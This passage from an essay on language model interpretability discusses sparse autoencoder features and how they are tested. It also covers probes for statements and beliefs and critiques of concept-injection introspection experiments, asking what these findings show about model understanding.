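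The third reason is the weakest. Beckmann and Queloz infer from it that the model actively exploits the feature but, as with the sentiment neuron, forcing the feature to an extreme value doesn't show that the model normally uses it. A better test would be to remove the feature and see whether the model gets worse at answering questions about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether sparse autoencoders find a model's own features.

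A language model can use a general rule for a task in parallel with memorised answers and crude shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task, instead of whether the model as a whole understands. They do not claim that language models understand as people do.

Yetman argues only that representations drive some of what language models do, and that memorisation and table look-up can't explain everything they do. This leaves open whether the representations are concepts, whether they amount to understanding, and whether they are about the world or only about text. A feature that responds to the word "tree" in twenty languages could still be about words, though that is harder to argue if it also responds to photographs of trees.

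Understanding trees also involves knowing facts about them, such as that they have roots. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines ways to find representations of whole statements, such as that there is a white piece on a particular square of an Othello board. Like Harding, it raises the problem that probes show what a network's activity correlates with and not what the activity does.

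Other philosophers have used this distinction to challenge specific claims about language models. According to Williams and colleagues, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined probes that seemed to reveal whether a model believed a statement. The probes did not generalise well, and Levinstein and Herrmann argued that information about truth is a belief only if it also drives the model's behaviour in the right way. Other researchers then built better datasets and added interventions.

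Anthropic researchers injected a concept into a model's activity and tested whether the model could detect it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2026 that the results show a model can detect that something has changed, but not that it has direct access to which concept the researchers injected. A feature can therefore influence a model's output even if the model cannot reliably report what the feature represents.
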